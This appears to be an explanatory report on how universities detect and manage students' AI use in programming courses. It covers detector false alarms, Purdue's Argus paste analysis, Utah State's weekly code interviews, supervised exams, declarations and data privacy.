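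Even a low error rate adds up over a term. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest programs, and 300 honest students each submit 13 assignments. It would flag about three students on each assignment. If the errors are independent, each student has a 12% chance of at least one false alarm during the term (1 − 0.99¹³). The errors probably aren't independent, though, because a student's usual style may set off the detector repeatedly. A teacher could easily mistake those repeated flags for strong evidence.

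In the HEPI survey, 42% of students said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, and one who had never used it to write an assignment described a "constant worry" about detectors. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) examines the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and concludes that universities increasingly rely on declarations, oral examinations and admissions, with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect.

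### Non-native writers

Most evidence that AI detectors treat non-native English speakers unfairly is about prose. In the best-known test, from 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary and more predictable phrases.

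Those detectors are now old. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-alarm rates for two current ones, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT. The rates rose considerably when the researchers also counted essays labelled "mixed" as false alarms. The rates are for applicants in general, so they don't show whether detectors still falsely flag non-native writers more often.

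It is unclear how far this applies to programs. Python's keywords are the same for everybody, but comments and variable names are in ordinary language, and a beginner's code may be as predictable as a beginner's English. Non-native speakers are also among the regular AI users in the survey described by Times Higher Education. If a detector flags them more often, a university would have to find out how much of the difference comes from detector errors and how much from actual AI use.

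### Nearly half of a class at Purdue

Racovan and colleagues avoid some of these problems by looking at how students wrote the program. In their C course, students work on a university server that saves a copy of their code every time they test it. The Argus software then gives each student a score based on features of C that the course hasn't taught, comments that mention an AI model, and bursts of at least 30 new lines at 15 or more lines a minute, which usually mean that somebody pasted the code.

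The average score rose from 0.5 in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, to 4.2 in 2025 and 11.9 in 2026. In 2026, three staff members separately reviewed the students with the highest scores and then agreed on each case. They flagged 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first exam. Each reviewer spent about eight hours, with a median of 1.5 minutes per student.

Flagged students averaged 61.9% on supervised written exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Those flagged for a single assignment averaged 69.4%, and those flagged for eight or more averaged 54.4%. These lower scores make the flags more believable for the group as a whole, because students who had written all their own homework should have been able to write similar code in the exam. They don't prove that AI use lowered anyone's score, because weaker students may have used AI more.

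The exam results cannot confirm an individual case either. A student may have pasted lines from another editor or learned untaught features in an earlier course. For reasons like these, the reviewers cleared four of the 150 students with the highest scores. The very low scores from 2022 suggest that Argus rarely mistook human code for AI code then. But a student today may have learned some untaught features from ChatGPT's explanations and used them in honest work.

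### Rules and declarations

*Making AI work for students* (2026), by England's university regulator, the Office for Students, examines how institutions are responding to AI. Drawing on conversations with more than 300 students and staff between June and September, it concludes that students are often unsure what the rules allow, that detectors are not consistently reliable, and that universities usually can't be certain whether a student has followed the rules. It recommends secure assessment, where students work without access to AI, as often the most effective approach.

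This is informed opinion, not a measurement of what works. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, notes that 91 of the participants were students or their representatives, and finds the conclusions fairly obvious. She argues that universities, many of which have little money for these changes, need help with how to make them.

A ban on AI in unsupervised homework depends mostly on students' honesty. In the survey of more than 6,000 students, 67% of AI users said they would not use it for an assessment if told not to. Even if they all keep their word, they could be competing with classmates who ignore the ban. The rules can also be hard to follow. QAA's *New research reveals the variability of policies, practices and student experience* (2026) describes differences between departments, and even between individual teachers, at the same university.

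Some courses allow AI if students declare it. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing teachers, describes a course in which every assignment has an AI disclosure at the top and students cite AI as they would a book. Declarations let honest students explain clearly what they did, but students who expect a penalty may be less honest. McVitty reports that students worry about declaring their own use and suspect that others gain from hiding theirs.

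Wonkhe (2026), a UK higher education publication, surveyed 1,055 students in February and March for a study of assessment. *Trained to stop learning* concludes that declarations of AI use may be making things worse. It also reports that students use AI differently when they will have to account for the work later, and that they describe using it on autopilot when nobody will check. If that's right, talking with students about their code should do more than having them fill in a declaration form.

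### Weekly interviews at Utah State

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Utah State University allowed AI in its introductory programming course in autumn 2025, after banning it in autumn 2023 and 2024. After each weekly assignment, the 96 students had to explain their code to a teaching assistant or instructor in a 15-minute interview.

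The interview counted for 70% of the assignment grade and the program for 30%. A student with a perfect program who scored 20% in the interview would get 44% (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20).

Students pasted in a larger share of their code than in 2024, so they probably used AI more, and 27 of the 92 who answered a survey said they had AI write code. Exam scores were about 2% higher than in the earlier years, though not significantly so in statistical terms, and they don't suggest that the AI use did much harm.

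But the instructor also replaced lectures with videos to make time for the interviews and used class time for exercises, which may have helped students learn. Some students probably used AI during the ban, too. As in the security experiments, failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. A fairer trial would give everyone the same lessons and randomly assign half of the students to weekly interviews.

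Interviews also take 24 hours of staff time a week for 96 students, and would take 146 hours for a class the size of Purdue's. Interviewing a few randomly chosen students each week would take less time, and every student would still have to be ready.

### Supervised exams

Supervised exams are easier to run for a large class, and the Purdue results show that they can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in homework. However, they don't stop students from delegating the homework, and a student may discover the problem only after failing the exam. An early exam worth a small part of the grade would give students time to change their habits.

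Many universities had not taken this step when Policy Exchange, a think tank, sent information requests to 120 UK institutions in 2024. Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests 'immediately', urges report* reports that 78% relied on remote online exams for marks, and only 10% supervised all of them online. More may have changed since, because 65% of the students in the HEPI survey said AI had changed their assessment a lot.

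The University of Bath combines the two approaches. Each assessment there must either take place without AI or assume that students will use it, according to Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) in *Making AI work for students*, a blog post about the regulator's research. This at least removes the rule that is hardest to enforce, a ban on AI in work done at home. They say the policy has made Bath's assessments more resilient, but give no figures.

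### What students paste into assistants

The Sydney prompts contained assignment instructions, lab sheets, marking criteria and details of the students' own projects. Most of this is harmless, though a student working in a team may be sharing code that other people wrote. Shakiba and Chaffey graded the prompts by the student's contribution, not by how sensitive the contents were, so their results don't show how often students reveal private information.

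A student could easily share private data with an AI assistant by accident. One Sydney team was designing an app to coordinate water rescue volunteers. If a similar team tested its app with a real club's member list and pasted in the data to find an error, the assistant's provider would receive the volunteers' names and phone numbers. A student who pastes in a whole file may also send a database password written in the code. A coding agent increases this risk because it can open other files in the folder without the student choosing them.

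Companies that offer consumer AI assistants may use conversations for training unless the user opts out, while the versions that universities buy generally exclude this. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that universities provide such "ring-fenced" tools. In their survey, 38% of students said their institution provided AI tools, and 18% said weak data protection made them less likely to use AI. Even with a university account, students can replace real names with invented ones and remove passwords before asking for help.

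Efforts to catch misconduct also raise privacy questions. Argus works because the server keeps every intermediate version of a student's program, including failed attempts. Purdue tells students about this in class and in a message when they test their code, but a teacher who pastes a suspicious program into a public AI detector may be sending a student's work to another company without the student's permission.
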